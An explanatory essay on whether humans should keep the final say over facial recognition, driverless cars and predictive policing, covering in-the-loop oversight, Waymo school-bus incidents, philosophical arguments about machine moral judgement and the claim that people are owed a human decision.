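# Human judgement in ethically loaded AI decisions: facial recognition, autonomous vehicles and predictive policing

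## Three kinds of decision and the place of a human in them

Police forces and car companies now use software in decisions that officers and drivers used to make alone. Facial recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown person with stored photographs of known people to give police a name to investigate. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions, carries passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit or suffer it. Many philosophers, campaigners and lawmakers hold that a person must keep the final say in such matters. Under this arrangement, usually called human oversight, a person approves the system's output or watches it work, and can reject an output or stop the system.

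Suppose a shop camera records a robbery. A detective uploads a still from the video to facial recognition software, which returns ten faces from a police database, ranked by similarity. The man at the top of the list lives a mile from the shop, and the detective has to decide whether to arrest him.

Or suppose a driverless car has stopped opposite a school bus with flashing red lights. The last child got on a minute ago, but the lights are still on, and someone in a van behind is honking. The bus driver waves, which might mean "go" or might be for a parent on the pavement. The car can stay or move off.

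Suppose a town has had a run of burglaries, and software marks one residential street for extra patrols tonight. Patrol cars receive every marked street at the start of the shift, except any the duty sergeant strikes off. The sergeant knows that detectives arrested a burglar from that street this morning, and that half the neighbours complained last month after an officer searched a teenager there.

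These decisions are ethically loaded, first of all because they can do serious harm. A man who is wrongly arrested can lose his job, a car that moves off too early can kill a child, and officers who arrive looking for burglars may stop people who have done nothing wrong.

People also disagree about the right decision even when they agree on the facts. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, opened an inquiry into driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company said that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. Waymo's cars had committed at least two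 dozen. Comparing those counts requires knowing how many buses each group met, but better numbers probably wouldn't settle the dispute. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, while the district seems to question why its pupils should bear the extra risk at all.

Decisions can also depend on facts that no data field holds. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a paper by researchers in Oxford and Bristol, says that people often decide on contextual factors that are extremely hard to turn into data and weights. The bus driver's wave and the sergeant's memory of last month are such factors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) give a medical example in *Humans in the Loop*. A program that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion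 will be available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one.

### What the systems produce, and two ways of being wrong

Facial recognition has two uses that are easy to confuse. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the software compares a face with one stored photograph to test whether both show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, the software compares a face with every photograph in a database. The detective's search is identification, which is riskier because the robber may not be in the database and each additional photograph increases the chance that it includes a stranger who looks like him.

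Predictive policing also comes in two forms. A crime forecast predicts where and when crime will be recorded, and commanders use it to direct patrols. A risk score estimates how likely a named person is to offend or to be a victim. A forecast affects whoever is in the area when police patrol it, while a score stays attached to one person, and an officer or a judge may see it long after the events that produced it.

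Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm without a cause, as when the software matches the robber's face to an innocent man's (a false match) or a car brakes for a plastic bag. A false negative is a miss, as when the software fails to find the robber even though he is in the database, or a car doesn't brake for a child. Errors in crime forecasts are often hard to identify. If the patrol finds a quiet street, the forecast may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the burglar away.

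As Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out, a system tuned to catch more of the true cases will typically raise more false alarms as well. In face recognition, this trade-off depends on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. A higher threshold wrongly matches fewer innocent people but leaves more robbers unfound. Whoever sets it decides how many misses to accept to avoid one false match, before any detective uses the system.

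This matters for oversight because a person who checks results usually sees only the positives. The detective can reject all ten candidates, but she won't see the robber's face if the software ranked it eleventh. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes the same gap in an English programme to prevent falls among older people. One proposal was for a care practitioner to read the case notes of everyone the software predicted to be at risk and confirm or reject each prediction. Nobody would have read the notes of the people the software had not flagged.

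### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

With a human in the loop, a system's output takes effect only after a person has approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, nobody reviews the individual decision or can change it in time. For example, an employer fully automates rejections when its software scans applications and turns candidates down without human review.

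Writers define "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people who merely rubber-stamp the decision and many whom other writers place "on the loop". They define it this broadly because the law often puts a person into a process without making sure that the person can do any good there.

The detective's search has a human in the loop because no arrest follows until she decides to make one. The patrol has a human on the loop because the list goes out unless the sergeant intervenes. If the force required the sergeant to sign before any car left, the same software and forecast would have a human in the loop.

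Cars are harder to place, and engineers have their own scale for them. SAE International, the engineering association that wrote the standard, summarises it in a chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and three of them matter most here.

| Level | What the system does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, driver assistance | Steers and also controls speed | Supervise constantly, and steer or brake whenever safety requires it |
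| 3, automated driving | Drives, under limited conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4, automated driving | Drives, under limited conditions | Nothing; the car may have no pedals or steering wheel |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, describes Level 2 to drivers as "You drive, you monitor." In the terms used above, a Level 2 driver is a human on the loop but remains responsible for everything the car does. The levels are designed to describe roles, so a car's level is not evidence that anyone is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

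Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. They run under full automation for most of a trip, but remote assistance staff can answer a car's queries or suggest what it should do, without steering it. A real version of the school bus case occurred on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent remote assistance a prompt to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited for the answer, it had something close to a human in the loop. An agent in Michigan replied "No," although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

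These arrangements can also be sorted by how much the person can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This machine pauses at certain points, queries an outside source (the oracle) and carries on with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs, and halting the machine doesn't count as a different output.

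There are three set-ups, which differ in how many real queries the machine makes to the human. If it makes none, the human does "trivial monitoring": the output is a fixed function of the input, and the person can only block it. If it makes exactly one and then stops, with the person's answer as its output, the set-up is an "endpoint action" (formally, a many-one reduction). If it makes more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, the set-up is "involved interaction" (a Turing reduction). In the paper's example of a route planner, a driver may take or ignore a single route, choose among several, or answer a series of questions about the trip, after which the program might even suggest the train.

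Under this scheme, a detective who receives one name and can only accept or refuse it does trivial monitoring, even though she is in the loop by the usual definition. If she picks from ten candidates, that is an endpoint action. If she can also submit a second still, narrow the database and search again, that is involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the most opportunities to apply human values and scrutiny, though they accept that it makes the result harder to predict. The scheme measures only how much influence a person has, not whether her decision is right. The prompt in Austin was a real query by any reading, and the agent still answered it wrongly.

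### How much time there is

An arrest for last week's robbery can usually wait. The detective can spend a day finding out where the suspect was that evening, and the main drawback is that the real robber stays free a little longer. A sergeant has some hours to review a patrol list drawn up overnight. When a camera scans a crowd for wanted people, an officer has perhaps half a minute to check a match before the person has walked away.

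Emergency braking leaves no time for a remote worker to intervene. On 23 January 2026 a girl on her way to school in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings that a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, and that she reported minor injuries. At that speed a car covers about 7.6 metres per second, so if a remote worker had needed two seconds to look at the scene and respond, the car would have travelled about 15 metres in that time. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car slowed to under 6 miles per hour before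 contact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour, a figure that comes from the company's own model.

Having a person in the driver's seat hardly helps if the car hands over control in the middle of an emergency. Crootof and colleagues call a split-second handoff the most dangerous moment for a human to take over, because the handoff itself can cause deadly delay. They cite NHTSA's finding that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, gave up control less than one second before impact in sixteen instances.

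Where nobody can step in, human judgement has to go into the design. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, gives an example. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were in its way and moved off while its lights were still flashing. In November engineers changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying put. They ranked the two duties in advance, for every future encounter with a school bus. Their fix may not have been good enough. A year later NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The Austin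 incident of 12 January also happened after the fix, but in that case a person gave the wrong answer.

A decision made with these systems is rarely a single event. People chose which photographs went into the police database and which crimes count in the forecast. In the English falls programme, team members kept reminding one another that a call handler, not the software, decided each person's care by telephone. A colleague who worked on data privacy replied that passing the list of names to the call centre was also a decision.

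### Three grounds for requiring a human

People who want a human in these decisions argue from at least three grounds, and often run them together.

One argument for involving a human is that people will catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent them questionnaires, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human review. Researchers can measure whether people catch errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and neglect evidence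 against it, is one reason they might not.

Another reason for keeping a human in the decision is that machines cannot judge, in the sense of deciding a particular case by weighing what matters in it, including considerations that no rule or data field lists in advance. A forecast may estimate burglaries well, and it may still be wrong to send a patrol down that street tonight. On this view, only a person can make that judgement, even when the software has made no error that a checker could find.

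The remaining argument for involving a human is that people are owed a human decision. According to this argument, deciding something important about a person by processing their records treats them as an object, whatever the result. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this claim, in which a human's presence is itself a mark of respect, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because they can hear an objection, consider the circumstances or give reasons. The same concern lies behind part of European data protection law.

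Imagining better machines helps to distinguish the reasons for involving a person. If a face search never produced a false match and never missed anyone, nobody would need a person to catch its errors. If software could also interpret the bus driver's wave as well as a sensible adult can, the need for judgement would no longer be a reason to involve a person. The claim that people are owed a human decision would still stand, at least in its strong form, because it doesn't depend on the machine performing badly.

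Who should be involved also depends on why a human is needed. If the aim is to catch errors, a second program might do as well as a detective. If the aim is to exercise judgement, the person needs local knowledge and real freedom to depart from the output. If the man at the top of the list is owed a human decision, he needs an officer who will listen to him before arresting him.

Organisations have other reasons for keeping a person involved, some less respectable. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for that person, including slowing a process down, preserving jobs and giving the public someone to hold responsible. A person in the last role can become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

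## Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

People who say that a machine cannot make a moral judgement may mean that it will get hard cases wrong because it cannot pick up what matters in them, or that it isn't really judging even when it gets them right. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that critics of machine ethics don't always make clear which they mean, and uses the term "functionally moral" for a system that behaves morally without being a full moral agent. The difference matters to the sergeant with the patrol list, because if software can be functionally moral, it might one day draw up a fairer list than the sergeant does, and if it can't, somebody has to keep correcting its lists.

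### Skill that nobody has written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers would not match ordinary human skill. On his account, a skilled person takes in a situation as a whole and sees which features matter without working through rules. A computer can only apply explicit rules to separate facts, so it cannot have this skill. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced one goes by the sound and feel of the engine. In the same way, a local driver might see at once that the school bus driver is waving to a parent, but be unable to explain how.

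Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, accepts this description of skill but rejects the inference. He argues that behaviour that seems lawless at one level may still follow laws at another. Experienced drivers aren't aware of following rules, but a computer may still be able to carry out the processes in their brains. To show how far computers lagged behind people, Moor offered the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", a pun that people get immediately. Today's language models can explain it, which counts against Dreyfus's forecast that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was extremely unlikely, though it proves nothing about moral skill.

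Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make a narrower argument about morality, in a paper on autonomous weapons. The philosopher John Danaher lays it out in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

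They argue mainly that morality can't be codified. They quote John McDowell, who followed Aristotle in holding that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell thought that however subtle the code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to its author. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Waymo's engineers ran into a minor version of McDowell's problem when two sensible rules, to keep out of a bus's way and to stay put while its lights flash, conflicted.

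Even a complete list of principles might not be enough, because applying a principle takes judgement. Officers who may search people only on reasonable suspicion still have to decide whether a particular teenager's behaviour is suspicious.

Purves and colleagues say much less in defence of their opening premise, which is the weaker one. Danaher notes that a programmer does not have to state any moral principle, but can give a machine a method for drawing its own principles from a large set of cases. Face recognition software also learned from examples, without anyone having to write down what makes two photographs show the same person.

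McDowell's doubts were about rules that a person could state and follow. They are no evidence against a trained network, whose billions of adjustable numbers nobody could recite either. A defender of his argument could answer that the network is still a finite program, so anything it does is codified in a sense, but that would change the meaning of "codified" halfway through.

Purves and colleagues insist that their two claims, if true, hold for every future machine. Danaher replies that both rest on deeply uncertain metaphysics, and that predictions about what artificial intelligence can never do have often been wrong.

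In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) tries to extend the impossibility claim to machines that learn their principles from examples. The argument uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever (the halting problem). Passamonti concludes that moral reasoning is intractable for such machines. Moor had answered an argument of this type 45 years earlier, arguing that the limit seems to apply to people as well and that computers would probably be better than people at guessing which programs stop. A patrol list also has to be ready by the start of the shift, so both the sergeant and the software have to stop at some point, even if their reasoning is incomplete.

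### Choosing, reckoning and remorse

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' statements into questions. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that articles in medical journals then proposed that clinics use improved versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. Weizenbaum was stunned that psychotherapists thought so little of their own work.

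His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) separates deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately automate. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in things that have no place in a calculation, such as emotions, according to Just Tech's summary of the book. He argues, roughly, that judges and psychiatrists have to choose, and that choosing well depends on having lived a human life among other people. Because a computer hasn't lived one, he concludes that its grounds for a choice will always be alien to the people it affects, and that nobody should give it those jobs.

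In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum allows that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is a claim about what people ought to do, so better software doesn't refute it.

Moor thinks that Weizenbaum confuses being an outsider with being incompetent. A foreign doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the village, and a computer that has never had an infection may still give good advice on treating one. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain which rules it had used. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Moor's reply works well for infections because doctor and patient agree that the patient should get better, but less well for the sergeant's street,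 where residents disagree about how much intrusion a burglary justifies.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers already do superbly. Judgement, for Smith, is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation. It requires holding one's picture of the world accountable to the world itself, and caring when the two differ. Existing systems, including those that learn, process representations without this commitment, so they reckon but do not judge. Smith leaves open whether a future artificial system might judge, but he sees nothing in current methods that would lead to one.

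Suppose the detective learns that the man at the top of her list was in hospital on the night of the robbery. She discards the ranking because she wants to know who robbed the shop. The face search would return the same ten names, because it only compares photographs. A language model is a harder case for Smith, because it would probably change its answer if someone gave it the hospital record. Smith could reply that the model still doesn't care who did it, but that is a reason to expect worse decisions only if caring sometimes changes the answer, most plausibly in situations unlike any in the training data.

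Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, bases a different argument on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam enters the details into an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists. He does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow, although nobody would think it shallow to calculate a mortgage with an app or trust a mechanic about a noise in the engine.

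He explains the difference in steps:

1. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who remains responsible for the answer and may feel remorse about it.
2. Only someone whose life guilt could blight, and whose face and body let others tell real remorse from a show of it, can have a problem in this sense.
3. Machines have no such lives and no such faces or bodies.
4. So a machine's decisions are never moral decisions for the machine, however people programmed or trained it.

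Sparrow thinks that, for a similar reason, no collection of ethical statements could teach a machine ethics. The same advice can be profound from someone who has lived through the dilemma and banal when printed on a tea towel.

Many people would accept that Adam can't hand over his responsibility, but the app's advice may still not have been bad. Sparrow himself says that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* is more explicit. It says the problem lies in the nature of a computer's decisions and denies that they will be morally worse. A sergeant who needs a fair patrol list could accept all of this and still use the software.

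Sparrow's argument is stronger against a popular compromise, in which the machine handles routine cases and calls a person when it meets a moral problem. This requires the machine to recognise a moral problem. The Waymo car in Austin did request help, but on the factual question of whether it had detected a school bus with active signals. Engineers had already decided how the car should respond to the answer.

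### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also argue that there is something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it always picks the right target. Soldiers should act for the right moral reasons, they say, and a machine can't act for moral reasons at all. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war without feeling their moral force. They think most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy.

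Danaher imagines a human soldier with sound moral judgement who picks a wrong target 20 per cent of the time because they are slow and poorly informed. He compares the soldier with a machine that can't use moral reasons but picks a wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Few people living near the fighting would choose the soldier. Purves and colleagues partly accept this point because they think the lack of right reasons is a strong objection that a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh.

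Real soldiers also fall short of the ideal. Garry Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* cites a US Army survey from the Iraq War and calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to or had seen "staggering".

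Police officers and drivers do not reliably act from moral motives either. An officer may search a teenager out of irritation or to meet a target, which seems no better than acting for no reason. Moor observes that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Most commuters would not be allowed to drive if they had to act for conscious moral reasons.

A machine has to be compared with the officers and drivers a city actually has, and that comparison doesn't automatically favour the machine. Purves and colleagues separate mistakes of fact, moral judgement and execution, and accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. Braking late is a mistake of execution, while sending a patrol to a street that has already been patrolled enough is a mistake of moral judgement, which faster processing doesn't prevent.

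### Treating competence as a matter of evidence

Moor himself held that people need evidence, not just reasoning, to determine how well computers will make decisions. They can gather that evidence for any given kind of decision, but in 1979 he thought the answer was still unknown for most kinds.

The right evidence depends on how clear the standards for the decision are. Where they are clear, as in betting on horses, the record of hits and misses is enough. Where they are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, observers can't classify every decision as correct or incorrect, so they have to examine the reasons as well. On this scheme, naming the man in the photograph has clear standards, even if police don't always learn the truth. A forecast's record of predicting burglaries can't settle whether to patrol the street tonight, because the standards for that decision are fuzzy.

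Tasioulas points out that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein narrows a fuzzy decision to a clear one. A judge deciding on bail normally weighs the gravity of the charge, the strength of the evidence and the effect on the defendant's dependants, as well as the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. Sunstein considers only the prediction of risk when he argues that algorithms are superior. "The problem has been altered to suit the tool," Tasioulas says. Good results can also hide a bad method, as with an image classifier he mentions that successfully told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture.

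Moor applies his view even to the human veto. He argues that if computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than people do, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, there would be a strong moral case for removing the override. But he holds that computers should never set basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that values can't be kept out of computer decisions in this way, because the two are intertwined. The match threshold, which looks purely technical, is a good example of her point.

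### Tests of language models

Moor, quoted in Big Think, later suggested that people could assess a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify them. Researchers have since done both with language models, which are programs trained to predict text and then tuned to answer questions.

Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released an early attempt, Delphi, in 2021. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgements that ordinary Americans had made about short descriptions of actions, and it agreed with such judgements on more than 90 per cent of new examples. It rated killing a bear as wrong but killing one to save your child as acceptable. Users soon found that it also rated genocide as acceptable if the question added that this made everybody happy. Delphi showed that a machine can learn a good deal of everyday morality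 without a code, which weakens the codifiability argument. However, its scores measured agreement with popular judgements, which can be wrong.

Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to compare pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a person had written one passage and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. Participants, who didn't know this, rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than they would have by chance. The researchers suspect that participants recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality.

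The human writers in that experiment were students. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In the study, 900 Americans rated his advice and the model's on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. They found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

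Both studies measure how good moral advice sounds to people who don't have to act on it. Fluent prose probably makes advice sound better, and neither study had an independent standard for which advice was right. The studies still weaken the claim that a machine can't produce the kind of justification Moor asked for when standards are fuzzy. Sparrow would not be persuaded, having already granted Adam's app this ability.

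Consistency is a tougher test, because researchers can check it without knowing the right answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave the same dilemmas to several models and, in their first study, to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people: they more often chose to do nothing, even where acting would prevent greater harm. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a car should move off and when asked whether it should stay where it is. The biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. The researchers compared versions of a model with and without the tuning that makes it a chatbot, and concluded that the tuning was the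 likely cause.

Like models, people have an omission bias and give different answers when the wording changes. But a model's quirks would affect every police force that used it, not just one district as a sergeant's do.

Language models' answers to questions about values also match some cultures better than others. Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared an OpenAI model's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of about −0.70. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five OpenAI models against survey data from 107 countries and territories, and found that the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European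 countries. Telling the more recent models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. A police force could use that instruction, but where residents disagree, someone would still have to choose whose values to specify.

Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the exact figures may not hold for the systems of 2026. A more lasting limitation is that every experiment gave the model a written case or a survey question, so somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Judgement also includes noticing a consideration that nobody has listed. The sergeant has to remember last month's search of the teenager and see that it bears on tonight's patrol. A model that gave excellent advice after someone told it about the search would have shown only part of that skill.

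### Software with nothing to weigh

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgements as judgements about what is right or good. Neither a facial recognition system's similarity score nor a predictive policing system's expected number of burglaries is about what is right or good. Unlike language models, the software in the three fields mostly doesn't even process words about harm, fairness and promises.

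A face matcher has no input for the seriousness of the crime or for how an arrest would affect the suspect's job. Even if half the residents of a street complain, a crime forecast won't reflect their complaints unless someone adds a data field for them, and then it will reflect only what that field can record.

A car's motion planner, the software that chooses its path, comes closer. It compares possible movements by measures such as the risk of collision, and engineers choose those measures partly on moral grounds. The planner fits what Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, calls an "implicit ethical agent", a machine that designers constrain to behave safely, such as an aircraft's autopilot. He contrasts it with an "explicit ethical agent", which represents ethical principles and reasons about them. A planner can keep its distance from a child without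 representing the fact that children matter. It has no way to account for a consideration that the engineers overlooked.

These systems cannot weigh moral considerations because they don't represent any, and better accuracy at the same task won't change that. This is true whether or not machines could ever care about anything or feel remorse. A developer could attach a language model that reads complaints and incident notes before the patrol list goes out. The combined system would then represent some moral considerations. Whether it was competent would be an open question of the kind Moor describes, and difficult to test because the standards are fuzzy.

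A component doesn't always need a moral sense to work properly, and a brake is one example. People have to make the moral judgement at some stage, but the incapacity argument doesn't show that they should make it while watching a screen rather than when designing the system or deciding whether to buy a forecast at all.

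## Whether people are owed a human decision

Some people believe that a man facing arrest has a right to a human decision, however accurate the software is. They argue that his case should be considered on its own merits, that he deserves recognition from another human being, or that somebody has to answer for what happens to him.

People choose the design and training data of every automated system, so a right to "some human involvement" would rule nothing out. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects the usual arguments for such a right, but concludes that it would have to mean that a person considers the case after the machine has classified the individual. An engineer who set a facial recognition system's match threshold beforehand would not meet this requirement.

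### Ten features and an eleventh fact

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns defends human review by appealing to individual justice, the ideal of deciding each case on its own merits. He argues that a statistical model treats a person as a member of a class, and that only someone who can look beyond the model's features can decide the case on its merits.

Suppose software estimates how likely people are to be arrested again within a year, using ten features such as age, past arrests and missed court dates. Past records include 1,000 people with the same ten values as a man called Owen. Police arrested 300 of them again within a year, so Owen's risk score is 30 per cent. The police send officers to visit everyone who scores 25 per cent or more.

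The score is well calibrated, so about 30 per cent of the people who receive it are later arrested. But all of Owen's arrests came from fights with a neighbour who has since moved abroad, and none of the ten features records that. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people had a feud that ended the same way, and police rearrested only 2 of them. The rate for the other 960 is then about 31 per cent, but the rate for people like Owen is 5 per cent, far below the cut-off, so the score is a poor guide to his risk.

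Developers could add an eleventh feature for feuds that have ended, but the next man on the list may have had a stroke, and the one after him may have a brother who gave police the wrong name. Each of these facts matters a great deal in its own case, but most are too rare for the software to learn from, and nobody could list them all in advance. An officer who talks to Owen for ten minutes might learn about the neighbour without knowing to ask.

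Some facts change the right decision without changing the prediction. If Owen is nursing his dying mother, he may be as likely as before to get into trouble, but a visit from two officers this week would be cruel. A more accurate forecast of his next arrest wouldn't help, because the question is how to treat him.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) describes the same conflict in the courts, where predictive algorithms draw their authority from whole populations while the law is committed to individualised justice. The philosopher Christine Susienka writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She goes too far when she adds that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. If officers have time for one visit and know only the scores, they have a reason to choose someone at 30 per cent over someone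 at 2 per cent.

Human judgement also generalises from past cases. The officer thinks Owen is low-risk because, in her experience, feuds usually stop when one party leaves. That is a claim about people like Owen, perhaps based on half a dozen cases she remembers. Individual justice therefore makes more sense as the freedom to compare someone with different cases when a new fact turns up, since it can't mean judging without generalising. Software with a fixed list of features doesn't allow this.

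Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that algorithms, on their own, have too crude a model of which cases are relevantly similar, and that relying on them is therefore procedurally unjust in a society that is already structurally unjust. A police officer can make finer comparisons than an algorithm, but also worse ones, such as grouping a teenager with known troublemakers because of his accent.

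Binns has doubts about the arrangement too. In an earlier talk, *Human judgements in AI loops* (2020), he described the usual division of labour, in which algorithms find patterns across cases and reviewers consider the circumstances of problem cases. He warned that it may raise more ethical questions than it resolves. One obvious question is which cases get a reviewer. If officers listen only to people who complain, they will take Owen's story about the neighbour into account but miss the same story from a man who doesn't complain.

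### Recognition from another person

Susienka's main argument is about dignity, and she thinks it would hold even if human experts agreed with every decision the machine made. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She argues that when a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires somebody to understand what the decision means for that person and to take responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks a machine can't do it because it isn't conscious of itself and doesn't share human vulnerability.

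Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people before them. A judge who reads out a sentence that software chose, without making the judgement her own, has failed the defendant even if the sentence is correct. Susienka thinks the judge loses too, because people who stop making hard decisions get worse at making them and feel less responsible for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law herself may start to question whether it should be law.

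This sets a high standard for human oversight. Susienka doubts that anyone's dignity is protected by the compromise in which software decides and a person may override it. Reviewers will face pressure to accept the output, and signing a form doesn't amount to taking responsibility for its contents.

Huq thinks a machine's decision may respect people's dignity more than a human's. In busy courts and welfare offices, a powerful stranger may judge a person in minutes, discuss their failings in public and perhaps take a dislike to them. An impersonal decision spares them this. Many drivers would rather get a speeding fine from a camera by post than a lecture at the roadside. Huq suspects that the demand for a human decision is little more than an aesthetic preference, which today's children may not share as adults.

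Huq's hurried official isn't bearing moral weight in Susienka's sense, so the example doesn't refute her. It does show that having a human present is not enough, and that people could insist on a human decision and get a worse one than a machine would have made. Susienka accepts that someone from a group with a history of biased treatment might prefer a machine, and she doesn't want to stop them.

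Surveys and experiments can show what bothers people, but they can't settle what people are owed. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on how people perceive algorithmic decisions. Participants seemed to judge these decisions by much the same standards of justice that people apply to human ones. Huq reports that some nevertheless found it unfair to make an important decision from past data at all.

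### Whether an approver can take responsibility

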